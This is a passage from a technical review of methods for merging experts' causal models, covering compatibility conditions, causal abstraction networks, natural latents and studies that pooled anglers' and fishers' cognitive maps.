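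The second expert may have worked in a place where arrest policy never changed. For cases like this, the paper offers a weaker condition, MI4, which replaces MI2 and MI3. Each exogenous variable that only one expert included gets a default value, and the models need to agree only when those variables have their default values. The guarantees also hold only under those conditions. This is a serious limit for a government that wants to change its arrest policy, because the merged model would use the second expert's equations for repeat violence under the new policy, although that expert saw only the old one.

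In a third case, two models disagree about the causes of a single variable. Alrajeh and colleagues used Useem and Clayton's descriptions of prisons in Pennsylvania and Texas to build two models of how prisoners become radicalised. In both, radicalisation depends on order in the prison, the boundary between prisoners and radical communities, and missionary leadership inside the prison. In the Pennsylvania model, order depends on corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to move around. In the Texas model, it depends on rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation. Neither model dominates with respect to order, so the two are not fully compatible.

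Both experts may still be right, since order could have all six causes. Partial compatibility allows for this by letting each model include parents that are missing from the other. In the merged model, order has six parents, but its equation is defined only when one expert's extra causes have their default values. Neither expert knows what happens when corruption and rapid growth occur together, so the merged model leaves that case open. A claim counts as true if it holds under every way of completing the equation, false if it fails under every way, and undefined otherwise.

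The paper claims that the guarantees of Theorem 4.8 carry over to partially compatible models but omits the proof. One of these guarantees fails in the prison example. By the weaker standard, each model dominates the other with respect to the order variable, yet that variable has different parents in the two models. This seems easy to fix by using the Pennsylvania equation when the Texas causes have their default values, using the Texas equation when the Pennsylvania causes have theirs, and leaving the other cases open.

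Another option is decomposition, which divides each model into submodels that follow the causal order. Each submodel treats the variables it gets from earlier submodels as exogenous. The prison models split into four submodels each, and the two about the boundary with radical communities are fully compatible, so a policymaker can merge those without settling the dispute about order. The merged submodel suggests that rules on prisoners' clothing or on religious leaders could change the boundary, and through it radicalisation, in both states. That conclusion assumes the boundary works the same way in Texas as in Pennsylvania. The experts studied different prisons, so compatible equations are weak evidence that it does.

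Decomposition also suits inquiries in which each expert covers one institution. After the death of a child known as Baby P in Britain in 2007, separate experts examined social services, the police, the medical system and the courts. Alrajeh and colleagues divide a model of the case along similar lines. The model needs two submodels for social services, because a family visit can lead to a court hearing, which can lead to the child's entry on a protection register. Some of the parts reappear in a model of an earlier case, the death of Victoria Climbié. The paper suggests that policymakers prioritize failures that recur across cases.

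### How hard the checks are

If each equation is a complete table of values, a computer can check compatibility in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tables. But a table covering 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million rows. If the equations are compact formulas instead, Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the check is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. For example, suppose famine depends on a complicated formula in one model and always occurs in the other. The models agree only if the formula is true under every setting of its variables, and testing that is a standard hard problem. Partial compatibility is equally hard to check.

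Small models avoid most of this difficulty, and decomposition helps with large ones if their parts have few connections. Models with many connections between their parts are hard to divide usefully, and the effects of an intervention are also hardest to work out in these models.

### Does this escape the impossibility theorem?

Alrajeh and colleagues say their method avoids the theorem of Bradley and colleagues. They say it meets all the theorem's conditions except neutrality, the requirement to treat drawing and omitting an arrow alike. They consider neutrality unreasonable because it rules out keeping an arrow exactly when both experts draw it, a policy they find sensible.

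Universal domain requires a method to produce a merged model for every combination of acyclic graphs. Their method produces none for Experts 1 and 2, so it doesn't meet this condition, although they also say that the condition "clearly holds". The paper's statements about acyclicity and unbiasedness apply only if the merged model is defined.

The theorem is about experts who all use the same variables. As the famine case showed, such experts are compatible only if their models are identical, so the method gives an answer only when they already agree. In those cases it satisfies neutrality, since if all the experts reversed their judgment about an arrow, the merged model would reverse it too. The condition it gives up is universal domain, which is also the first that Bradley and colleagues consider relaxing. Their two proposals, agreement on the order of events in time and unidimensional alignment,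 still let experts disagree about arrows, whereas this method requires experts with the same variables to agree on every arrow.

An agency could extend the method to every panel by keeping only the arrows that all the experts draw. This unanimity rule would satisfy universal domain but violate neutrality, as the paper describes. It is also the rule that made a truce look useless against famine, so refusing to merge the models is better than using it.

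The method therefore addresses a different problem from the theorem's, one in which experts model different variables and some apparent disagreements are only differences in detail. It doesn't refute the theorem or resolve the disputes that the theorem covers.

### Asking people what they considered

Under domination, a missing arrow counts as a denial, even if the expert never thought about it. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a medical scientist who consults two experts about a chemical reaction. The first studies the reaction itself and knows that it depends on temperature. The second studies the production of B, one of the reactants, and knows that this also depends on temperature. Neither has considered what the other knows, yet their models are incompatible by the standard of Alrajeh and colleagues.

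The solution is to ask each expert to list, for every variable, everything they considered as a possible direct influence on it. This list is the variable's focus set. It includes the variable's parents and any other variables the expert considered but ruled out. The expert never considered the variables outside the set. This distinction would keep the pulmonologist who knows nothing about travel from accidentally voting against an effect of travel.

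Model M₁ can explain model M₂ with respect to C if it meets three conditions:

- C has the same possible values in both models.
- The first expert considered everything that the second expert considered as an influence on C.
- For any setting of the variables in the second expert's focus set, and any value that C can then take in M₂, there is a context in which C takes the same value in M₁ under the same setting.

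The merged model takes the equation for C from the model that can explain the other. In the chemistry example, the reaction depends on the amounts of two reactants, A and B, which depend in turn on two earlier quantities, A′ and B′. These range from 1 to 3, while A and B can range from 1 to 5. Both experts think that A = A′. They differ on the rest:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
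| Amount of B | B′ | B′ + 2 if freezing, otherwise B′ |
| A + B needed for a reaction | 9 if freezing, 5 if cool, 4 if hot | 5 |

The first model can explain the second with respect to the reaction, because it also requires a total of 5 when the temperature is cool. The second model can explain the first with respect to B, because it also gives B = B′ when the temperature is above freezing. The merged model therefore uses the second expert's equation for B and the first expert's equation for the reaction. These are its predictions in three cases:

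| Conditions | First expert | Second expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, A′ = 2, B′ = 2 | Reaction (4) | No reaction (4) | Reaction (4) |
| Freezing, A′ = 3, B′ = 3 | No reaction (6) | Reaction (8) | No reaction (8) |
| Freezing, do(A = 4), B′ = 3 | No reaction (7) | Reaction (9) | Reaction (9) |

The numbers in brackets are the totals of A and B. The last two rows show the benefit of merging. In freezing conditions with B′ = 3, raising A from 3 to 4 starts the reaction. The first expert would think that even A = 5 was too little, and the second would think no increase was needed.

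Asking experts whether they ruled out an effect or never considered it could also help in the famine example, by distinguishing a real dispute from a gap in someone's knowledge. Suppose Expert 1 had never considered whether conflict affects crop yields, and Expert 2 had never considered whether it affects famine directly. If each expert's equations match what the other's model predicts in peacetime, the merged model has Expert 3's graph. But if Expert 2 considered a direct effect and ruled it out, the two models are still incompatible.

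This more permissive method loses some of the earlier guarantees. It can create loops, for instance when one model has the arrows A → B and C → D and the other has B → C and D → A. Friedenberg and Halpern give a quick test for ruling out loops. If putting all the arrows from both models in one graph creates no loop, the merged model has none either.

The merged model can also fail to explain what one of the experts observed. In another example from Friedenberg and Halpern, the first expert thinks that C is true exactly when A and B differ. The second expert thinks that A and B always match, because both copy a third variable, and treats C as exogenous. In the merged model, C could never be true, although the second expert's model allows it. Friedenberg and Halpern call such pairs of models incompatible and recommend more experiments. They prove that when the merged model can explain both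 originals, it is the simplest model that can.

A deeper problem is that the third condition allows a different context for every observation. Suppose one expert finds that C always equals the sum of three quantities. Another has considered those quantities and thinks they have no effect, because C copies a variable D. The second model can "explain" the first if D happened to match the sum in every observation. The merged model would then use C = D, which reduces the first expert's findings to a long coincidence. To guard against this, Friedenberg and Halpern count how many contexts an explanation needs and suggest rejecting explanations that need too many, and some limit of this kind seems essential.

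The second condition has a weakness too. It favors people who have considered many variables, regardless of how much they know about them. Lin and colleagues contrast their pulmonologist with a practitioner whose knowledge is broad but uncertain. If the practitioner has considered every variable, the model of a specialist with a narrower focus can never explain the practitioner's model, so the specialist's equation never replaces the practitioner's, even on the specialist's own subject. Checking whether one model can explain another is also harder in the worst case than checking a single formula, because each setting requires a search for a context that fits.

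### Choosing an intervention when models conflict

When some models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues give each possible merger a probability. The policymaker first decides how likely each expert is to be right. The method treats these judgments as independent, assumes that at least one expert is right, and rules out any group whose models are incompatible, since its members can't all be right. Each compatible group gets a weight equal to the probability that all its members are right and all the other experts are wrong. The policymaker then rescales the weights to sum to one.

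The paper's example adds a specialist who accepts Expert 1's account of famine and thinks government corruption causes the conflict. The specialist's model is compatible with Expert 1's but not with Expert 2's. The policymaker has a confidence of 0.6 in Expert 1, 0.4 in Expert 2 and 0.5 in the specialist.

| Who is right | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
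| Expert 2 only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Specialist only | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Expert 1 and the specialist | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The next step is to find which interventions would work in each model. Alrajeh and colleagues define an intervention against an outcome as a set of changes that would prevent it, with no unnecessary changes. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and neither would miss, stopping Suzy alone doesn't save the bottle, so the intervention is to stop both. Deciding whether a set of changes qualifies is co-NP-complete, because it requires checking that no smaller set would do. If the agency can change only two or three variables at a time, it can try every combination.

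An intervention's chance of success is the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose the region has war and famine despite good rains, and ending the war would end the famine in every model. A truce then succeeds in all four rows of the table. Guarding the fields succeeds only if Expert 2 is right, which has a probability of 14 per cent. If the war would end without corruption, a campaign against corruption succeeds in the two rows where the specialist is right, which have a total probability of 54 per cent. The agency can compare these chances with each policy's cost.

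The independence assumption is doubtful when experts have learned from the same studies, and it can't hold in this example. The specialist's model contains everything in Expert 1's model, so the specialist can't be right if Expert 1 is wrong. The third row should therefore have a probability of zero, for the same reason that the method excludes incompatible groups. Removing that row lowers the chance of success from 54 to 41 per cent for the campaign against corruption, and raises it from 14 to 18 per cent for guarding the fields.

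Even when the experts' models are completely compatible, the merged model isn't certain. In the domestic violence case, where confidence is 0.6 in the first expert and 0.7 in the second, the formula gives the merged model a probability of 0.48, because either expert may be wrong. (The paper gives 0.41, which doesn't follow from its formula.) An expert who is unsure can also submit several models, each with a probability. This is useful for the second account of domestic violence, which doesn't specify whether more violence leads to more arrests or fewer.

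Friedenberg and Halpern use the same weights but suggest a penalty for mergers that need many contexts to explain the experts' observations. In an example with three experts, the two possible mergers have a combined probability of 76 per cent without a penalty. Dividing each weight by the number of contexts reduces this to 42 per cent, and a penalty that grows exponentially reduces it to about 11 per cent. (The printed figures imply 4 per cent, because the paper applies the exponential penalty only to the mergers, not to the single models.) The paper leaves the choice of penalty to the decision-maker, who could choose one that gives the answer they want.

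A policymaker may also need the pooled model to satisfy an ethical requirement. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) describes a university that wants to predict which PhD applicants to admit. The prediction must be counterfactually fair, meaning it would have been the same if an applicant's gender had been different. One way to ensure this is to ignore gender and everything it affects. Two professors, Alice and Bob, agree that gender affects work experience, but only Alice thinks gender also affects an applicant's choice of department, which affects their final mark.

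The university can remove everything that either professor thinks gender affects and then keep only what both would use, which leaves just the cover letter. Or it can first keep only the arrows that both professors draw and then remove the effects of gender, which leaves the department, the mark and the cover letter. The first method is safer if Alice is right, but one careless expert could leave the university with no variables to use. In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, Zennaro and Ivanovska use the pooled graph only to decide which variables are allowed. They then run each expert's own model and pool the predictions, so they don't need a shared set of equations.

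*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that people must choose or merge models before drawing conclusions. When a decision passes through several experts, each acts on their own model, so the paper measures how much the differences between the models affect the decision. This helps show whether a dispute matters. But an agency with a single budget still has to choose between a truce and guards on the fields, and if the best choice differs between models, it has to decide how much weight to give each one.

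## When people divide the world into different variables

The method of Alrajeh and colleagues lets experts include different variables but assumes that variables with the same name are the same variable. People can also describe the same thing without sharing any variables. One person might describe a region's harvest by its total food output Y, and another by its grain G and livestock L. Neither model contains the other's variables, so nobody can vote on their arrows or average their tables until someone translates between the two sets of variables.

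### Coarse and fine variables

A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one under which matching interventions have matching effects. It assigns each group of detailed variables to a coarse variable and gives a rule for converting their values. In the food example, grain and livestock form one group and the rule is Y = G + L.

The test of such a map is interventional consistency. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) describes this as getting equivalent outcomes whether one intervenes in the detailed model and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then carries it out in the coarse model.

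Whether food output passes the test depends on what causes famine. Suppose first that famine occurs whenever total output is below 8, and then that it occurs whenever grain is below 5:

| Intervention | Total output | Famine if the total matters | Famine if only grain matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(G = 8, L = 2) | 10 | No | No |
| do(G = 2, L = 8) | 10 | No | Yes |

Both interventions translate to do(Y = 10), so the coarse model must predict the same outcome for both. If famine depends on the total, "no famine" is right in both cases. If it depends only on grain, no equation linking famine to Y can be right in both.

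A different coarse variable may still work. If hunger depends on 3G + L, because grain feeds more people per tonne, then 3G + L is a good summary of the harvest for predicting hunger and G + L is not. G + L might still be the right variable for working out how many lorries are needed to carry the harvest. So a translation that suits one question can fail for another.

The failure may not show up in past records. Suppose only grain matters, but the region has always produced four parts grain to one part livestock. Grain then falls below 5 exactly when the total falls below 6.25, so someone who tracks only the total could have predicted every past famine. Their model fails when a policy, such as a cattle subsidy, changes the mix.

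Interventional consistency also covers only the interventions the coarse model can express. Setting grain to 8 and leaving livestock alone doesn't fix the total, so it has no counterpart in the coarse model. Even with a perfect translation, an agency can't use the model of someone who thinks in totals to predict what a grain subsidy would do.

### Seeing one model through another

In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) propose a way for people with different variables to communicate while keeping their own models. They treat every causal model as one person's imperfect view and consider it ill-posed to ask for the single true model. Two people can communicate if both of their models have an interventionally consistent abstraction to the same coarser model. For example, one person's chain X → Z → Y and another's P → W → T → L might both reduce to U → M.

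To send a belief, the first person translates it up into the shared model, and the second translates it down into their own variables. D'Acunto and Battiloro call the result relative causal knowledge, meaning what the first person knows from the second person's perspective. Anything in the first model that the shared model leaves out is lost. D'Acunto and Battiloro argue that sending the whole model would still require translation, because the receiver would have to restate it in variables they can use.

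People who have no shared model can communicate through intermediaries, but this loses more information. In the paper's main example, A and B share a variable X, and B and C share a variable Y. B has five variables. The first three make up X and the last three make up Y, so only the third belongs to both. Suppose X and Y are each the average of their three variables, and B takes a rise of 9 in X to mean that each of the first three variables has risen by 9. Y then rises by 3, so C hears of a rise one third as large as the one A reported. If the two groups didn't overlap, C would hear of no change. If there were a second route from A to C, the message might arrive in a different form, because relative causal knowledge depends on the path.

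A shared model can also be too coarse to settle a dispute. D'Acunto and Battiloro imagine a sudden fall in a company's share price. Analysts blame market sentiment, managers blame a poor earnings report, institutional investors worry about regulation, and small shareholders point to panic on social media. All four might agree on a model in which bad news lowers the price, but that model wouldn't help the company decide whether to talk to regulators or to its critics online.

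Once B has translated A's beliefs, B can average them with their own. The paper's Theorem 1 is meant to justify this step. It states that the average of distributions a causal model produces under various interventions is itself a distribution the model could produce under some intervention that adds no arrows. The earlier drought and conflict example is a counterexample, because no such intervention could produce the correlation that averaging creates. The later paper by D'Acunto and colleagues avoids the problem by letting each person hold a mixture of several causal models, since an average of mixtures is another mixture.

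### Networks of causal abstractions

That later paper studies a more specific arrangement, the causal abstraction network. Each link joins a detailed model to a coarser abstraction of it, so the pair doesn't need a third model. Every detailed variable belongs to exactly one group. All the translations are linear, so each coarse variable is a weighted sum of the detailed variables in its group. The same weights, used in reverse, embed the coarse model in the detailed one.

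D'Acunto and colleagues call a network consistent if embedding a coarse model in a detailed one and then abstracting back always returns the original. If V is the matrix that embeds the coarse variables, this means VᵀV = I. The condition fixes the scale of the coarse variables, so food output has to be (G + L)/√2 instead of G + L. Embedding it back in the detailed model divides the total evenly. A harvest of 8 + 2 therefore comes back as 5 + 5, which preserves the total of 10, as the condition requires, but not the original split.

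A global section gives every person in the network a probability distribution so that the condition on every link is satisfied. D'Acunto and Battiloro require only that linked people agree after translating their beliefs into the shared model. Causal abstraction networks are stricter, because each detailed distribution must be exactly the one produced by embedding the coarser one. Someone who thinks in grain and livestock must therefore believe that the two are always equal. If they think a split of 8 + 2 is possible, there is no global section, even if they agree with their neighbour about every total.

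By the paper's Theorem 20, a connected and consistent network has a global section if and only if its variables can be given values, not all zero, that make all the embeddings hold at once. All such solutions, together with the all-zero one, form the kernel of a matrix called the connection Laplacian. The kernel has at most as many dimensions as the coarsest model has variables, so the person with that model limits how much variation the shared model can contain. The kernel reaches this maximum only if every other model can be reached from the coarsest one by moving from coarser to finer models.

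Beliefs spread through the network in rounds. In each round:

1. Each link mixes the detailed person's distribution with the embedded version of the coarser person's.
2. Each person translates the mixtures from all their links into their own variables and averages them.
3. Each person averages the result with their previous distribution.

The process converges to a global section if the network is connected and consistent, a global section exists, and everyone's own belief keeps some weight (Theorem 25). Someone has to choose the weights at every step, and the choice affects the outcome. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that a controller could use the weights to shut out a suspicious participant, or to bias the whole network towards one participant's beliefs. They compare the process to the standard models in which people reach consensus by repeatedly averaging their opinions.

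The food example shows how convergence can lose information. Suppose the coarse thinker is certain that total output is 10, and the detailed thinker is certain that it consists of 8 units of grain and 2 of livestock. Their beliefs don't conflict. With the mixing weights at one half, as in the paper's example, each round moves a quarter of the detailed thinker's remaining confidence in 8 + 2 to 5 + 5. After ten rounds, the detailed thinker gives 8 + 2 a probability of about 6 per cent and 5 + 5 about 94 per cent. The procedure treats the coarse thinker's lack of opinion about the split as a belief that it is even, which is the same mistake as counting a missing arrow as a vote against the arrow.

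The paper's worked example, which has one model with three variables and two coarser models with two each, has the same feature. After 100 rounds, each of the three distributions lies along a single line. The translation weights imply that the detailed model's three variables then rise and fall together in the fixed proportions 83:17:56. The three distributions fit together, but only because the network has removed all the variation that the two coarser models don't share.

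### Five traders and some synthetic networks

D'Acunto and colleagues illustrate the framework with a simulated trading system of five AI agents. They use real daily returns for American industries, grouped into five portfolios at one level and ten at the other. The coarsest agent invests only in the five broad portfolios, while the other four hold combinations from both levels. The coarsest agent's beliefs are a mixture of three causal models, one fitted to a year of falling prices (2022, probability 0.3), one to a mixed year (2023, probability 0.6) and one to a year of rising prices (2020, probability 0.1).

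The researchers generated the other agents' beliefs by embedding the coarsest agent's beliefs, so the system was at a global section from the start. They then tested whether their algorithm could recover the hidden network from the five distributions, given the grouping of industries. It found every link and no false ones, but its translation weights were slightly inaccurate.

Those inaccuracies changed the agents' investments. With the true weights, the second agent would put 35 per cent of its money in one group of three industries and 65 per cent in another, spread evenly within each group. With the learned weights, it would put nearly the same shares into just one industry from each group. The authors consider the two portfolios much the same from the agent's point of view, and they are, because the industries in a group move in lockstep in a global section, so spreading money among them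 doesn't reduce risk. In a real market, the concentrated portfolio would be riskier. The authors acknowledge that the two strategies might perform differently in a realistic backtest, which they didn't run.

In another exercise, they took five investors who divide their money equally among everything they can buy, and asked what the coarsest agent would have to believe for these portfolios to be the best choice. They let the agent's estimates vary by up to 10 per cent. If the investors care little about risk, the agent must put most of its probability on the rising market. If they care more, it must put almost all of it on the mixed one. This is a neat use of a shared model to infer beliefs from behaviour. But the trading test doesn't address the harder problem of getting agents who start with different beliefs to agree, and it provides no evidence that the system would make money.

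In *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026) test a faster learning method, SPECTRAL, on synthetic data. SPECTRAL assumes that each model's variables together follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They built networks of ten models, each with between 2 and 20 variables, and linked the models in a chain, a star or a tree. In 30 simulations of each shape, SPECTRAL never reported a link that didn't exist, and it found nearly all the real ones when it could try up to 100 random starting points for each link.

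The longer paper includes a harder test that withheld the grouping. The test reduced a model with six variables to two and tried every possible grouping. Only the true grouping gave a near-perfect match. When the coarse model was instead made by mixing all six variables together, so that no proper abstraction existed, no grouping came close. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small data set, and trying every grouping would quickly become impossible with more variables.

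The learning algorithms handle only linear translations and either normal distributions or mixtures of them, although much of the theory is more general. The user normally has to specify which detailed variables belong to which coarse one. The algorithm for mixtures also isn't designed for large models or large networks, and D'Acunto and colleagues say the whole approach still has few real-world applications.

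The algorithms learn only from observed distributions, without data on interventions, and this is their most important limit for causal purposes. The 2026 paper guarantees interventional consistency only for the structure of a learned translation, and only because the user supplies the grouping. In a region that has always produced four parts grain to one part livestock, such an algorithm could find a translation that matches the records perfectly but fails when a subsidy changes the mix.

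### Translations that go round in a circle

Even if every pair of people can translate perfectly, the group may have no useful shared model. Suppose A, B and C each describe the food market as "high" or "low", but A means prices, B means demand and C means supply. A's "high" translates to B's "high" because high prices go with high demand. B's "high" translates to C's "high" because high demand draws in high supply. C's "high" translates to A's "low" because high supply goes with low prices. Each translation is reasonable by itself, but applying all three in turn changes A's "high" to "low".

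Let p be the probability that A gives to "high". B must then give "high" the probability p, and so must C. But C's "high" is A's "low", which has probability 1 − p. So p = 1 − p, and only a 50–50 belief fits all three translations. The problem appears only when someone combines the translations, just as the causal loop appeared only when J, K and L combined their models by voting.

The consistency condition for causal abstraction networks doesn't rule this out. It concerns translating from a coarse model to a detailed one and back, and a translation that swaps "high" and "low" in one direction swaps them back in the other. In the paper's notation, the three translations are 1, 1 and −1, and each satisfies VᵀV = 1. The paper's networks run from coarse models to finer ones, so three people with equally detailed models don't form one. But the same reversal can occur when two detailed models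 are both linked to the same two coarse models.

The separate condition in Theorem 20 does detect the reversal. If "high" is +1 and "low" is −1, the translations require a = b, b = c and c = −a, so all three must be zero. By the theorem, there is then no global section. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because swapping "high" and "low" leaves the 50–50 belief unchanged, so that belief still satisfies the definition of a global section. The proof assumes that if beliefs match along every link, some set of values must also match around the whole loop, but here only zeros do. The conclusion is still right for practical purposes, since an agency learns nothing from a shared 50–50 belief.

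An agency can check for reversals by following the translations round each loop and seeing whether "high" comes back as "high". Three people who are all linked form one loop, while ten form 36 independent loops, and checking those covers the rest. A network without loops can't produce reversals. This is one reason to be careful with the synthetic results, since chains, stars and trees have no loops.

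### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* which concepts are certain to be translatable, whether between people from different cultures or between people and AI systems. They consider two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which they infer rather than observe. Their latent variables may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers.

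She has this guarantee if and only if her variable meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so it accounts for everything that connects them. Bob's variable must meet this condition too.
- *Redundancy.* One can work out the value of the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no further information about a distant one.

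The guarantee holds because everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, which mediates between them. Alice's variable can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. He could equally use X₂. So for Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

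Redundancy is very hard to satisfy. Suppose two villages each record whether a year was good or bad, and their records agree nine years out of ten. Alice's variable would have to take the same value whether she read it from the first village's record or the second's, even in years when the records differ. Only a constant can do that, and a constant can't explain why the records usually agree. So these records have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that some cases don't even have a good approximate one.

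Their theorems allow for approximation, which they measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most m bits and redundancy by at most r bits, then Bob's variable leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

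Using more evidence can bring a variable closer to being a natural latent. A single farm's harvest is a poor guide to the season's rainfall, because pests and bad luck also affect it. But if rain is all that links the farms in a region, you should be able to estimate the rainfall quite accurately from 500 harvests, or from another 500. Rainfall is then close to a natural latent between the two groups of farms. Total food output may not be a natural latent between a grain market and a livestock market, because you can't work out the total from either market alone. Bob could explain the connection between the markets by drought alone, and Alice couldn't work out from his variable how much food there was.

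Natural latents also prevent reversals like the one among A, B and C. If all three people use exact natural latents for the same pair of observations, X₁ alone determines the value of each person's latent. Translating then means matching the values that go with the same X₁, so translating from A to B to C and back to A always returns the starting value.

The guarantee has two large gaps for combining causal models. It applies only if people already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Experts 1 and 2 don't do so for conflict and crop yield, because only Expert 1 considers them independent. The guarantee also covers only the variables, not the arrows between them, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the arrows.

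## How well pooled causal maps perform

A pooled graph can be free of loops, keep every independence that the experts share, and still be wrong. To test whether it is more accurate than its sources, researchers need a reference model. They have used scientists' models when the sources were people. For algorithms, researchers can generate data from a known graph and count how many arrows each algorithm gets right.

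### Pike anglers and scientists

The most detailed test with people concerns northern pike in Germany, where angling clubs manage many of their own waters. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) collected causal maps from 135 anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers. At workshops, each person drew a fuzzy cognitive map, which has arrows between concepts such as spawning grounds, cormorants and angling pressure, and a strength between −1 and 1 for each arrow. These maps may contain loops, so averaging them always gives another valid map, as Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) point out in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*. The strengths are people's ratings, not probabilities or measured effects.

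The researchers averaged the maps of 17 fishery scientists into a reference model. They pooled the other 218 maps by averaging within each of the three groups and then taking the median of the three averages for every arrow. To compare a pooled map with the scientists' map, they kept only arrows with a strength of at least 0.33 in either direction and divided the number of arrows found in both maps by the number found in at least one. The combined map of all three groups scored about 70 per cent, the maps of single groups between 53 and 63 per cent, and a pool of randomly generated maps about 30 per cent. The combined map also came closest to the scientists' map in 10,000 simulated scenarios, in which the researchers fixed the values of some concepts and let the changes spread through each map.

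Some of this agreement may come from the scientists' own teaching. German anglers have to take a 30-hour course that covers aquatic ecology, and 85 per cent of the fisheries managers had trained in fisheries management. Aminpour and colleagues argue that any fault in the reference model affects all the comparisons equally, but a mistake that scientists pass on in their courses would make the people who took those courses look more accurate than they are. The participants also received a standard set of concepts, so the study offers little evidence about groups that disagree over which variables matter.

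Agreement with scientists is a sensible goal for managing pike, but it is different from representing what the participants think. The anglers' map gave special importance to angling pressure, and the managers' maps to habitat. The pooled map came closer to the scientists' view by giving less weight to both. It therefore describes how anglers understand their lakes less accurately than the average of the anglers' own maps does.

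### Why a larger crowd did worse

Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (2020), reprints the pike study with a comparison of five pooling rules:

| Pooling rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 218 people | 0.36 |
| Average of the three group averages | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of the group averages | 0.59 |
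| Geometric mean of the group averages | 0.62 |
| Median of the group averages | 0.65 |

A score of 1 would be a perfect match with the scientists. The scores combine structure and simulated behaviour and measure error relative to the worst group, so a score of 0.65 does not mean that 65 per cent of the arrows were right.

As the researchers added people, the error under the one-step average fell and then began to rise, while the error under the two-step median kept falling. Aminpour and colleagues attribute the rise to social influence. Anglers talk to other anglers, so a larger crowd accumulates their shared biases, and common knowledge displaces what specialists know.

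The formula for the average suggests a simpler cause than shared bias, which would stop an average from improving beyond some point but wouldn't normally make it worse as more people joined. The formula divides each arrow's total strength by the number of people who drew it, not by the number of people in the crowd. If one angler draws an arrow of strength 0.8 from algae to cormorants and the other 217 people leave it out, the pooled map contains it at 0.8. Each new person can therefore add arrows but can't weaken an arrow by omitting it. Taking the median of the three groups removes most of these odd arrows, because an arrow that appears in only one group has a median of zero if a missing arrow counts as zero.

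A good reason for dividing this way is that it doesn't treat an omitted arrow as a denial of the link. Lin and colleagues mention a map of 394 variables, built from about 100 people's judgments, which has 154,842 possible arrows. No participant could have considered them all. But the pike maps had only 19 concepts, most of them laid out in front of the participants, so leaving out an arrow was more likely to be deliberate. Another remedy is to require a minimum level of support. *Effects of acid mine drainage from collapsed tailings dam* (2026), a study of riverside communities in Zambia, included a link in the pooled map only if it came from at least 30 per cent of respondents.

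The choice of pooling rule also complicates the claim that mixing different kinds of people improves the result. The researchers pooled the mixed crowd with the two-step median but each single group with the one-step average. With the one-step average, the mixed crowd's error in the simulated scenarios was 94 per cent of the largest group error. Diversity therefore helped only when the rule filtered out unusual arrows. A fairer test would filter the single groups' arrows too, for example by dividing the anglers into three random subgroups and taking the median of their averages.

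### Striped bass and the search for replications

A second study gave people more freedom in choosing their concepts. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems*, collected maps of the striped bass fishery in Massachusetts. According to the earlier version in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew maps online. They had to include five concepts, such as water temperature and the abundance of prey, and could add any others. Eight fisheries experts then rated the pooled maps on a seven-point scale without knowing which group had produced which. These are their average ratings, converted to percentages:

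| Pooled map | Structure | Predicted effects of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed crowd | 65 | 75 |
| Managers | 55 | 50 |
| Recreational fishers | 48 | 39 |
| Commercial fishers | 43 | 39 |

The experts also judged whether each map left out necessary concepts or included unnecessary ones. They found such errors in about 20 per cent of the mixed map's composition, compared with 32 to 55 per cent for the single groups' maps.

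Blind rating is an improvement because the experts couldn't favour the managers' map based on who had drawn it. But the researchers again applied the median to the mixed map, which reduced it to 23 concepts and 59 arrows, and this pruning may explain some of its advantage. The published version adds a test with virtual groups, whose maps the researchers generated at random from the real ones. The more diverse virtual groups came closer to an established model of the fishery. This is useful support, although the virtual maps only recombine the beliefs of the 32 real participants.

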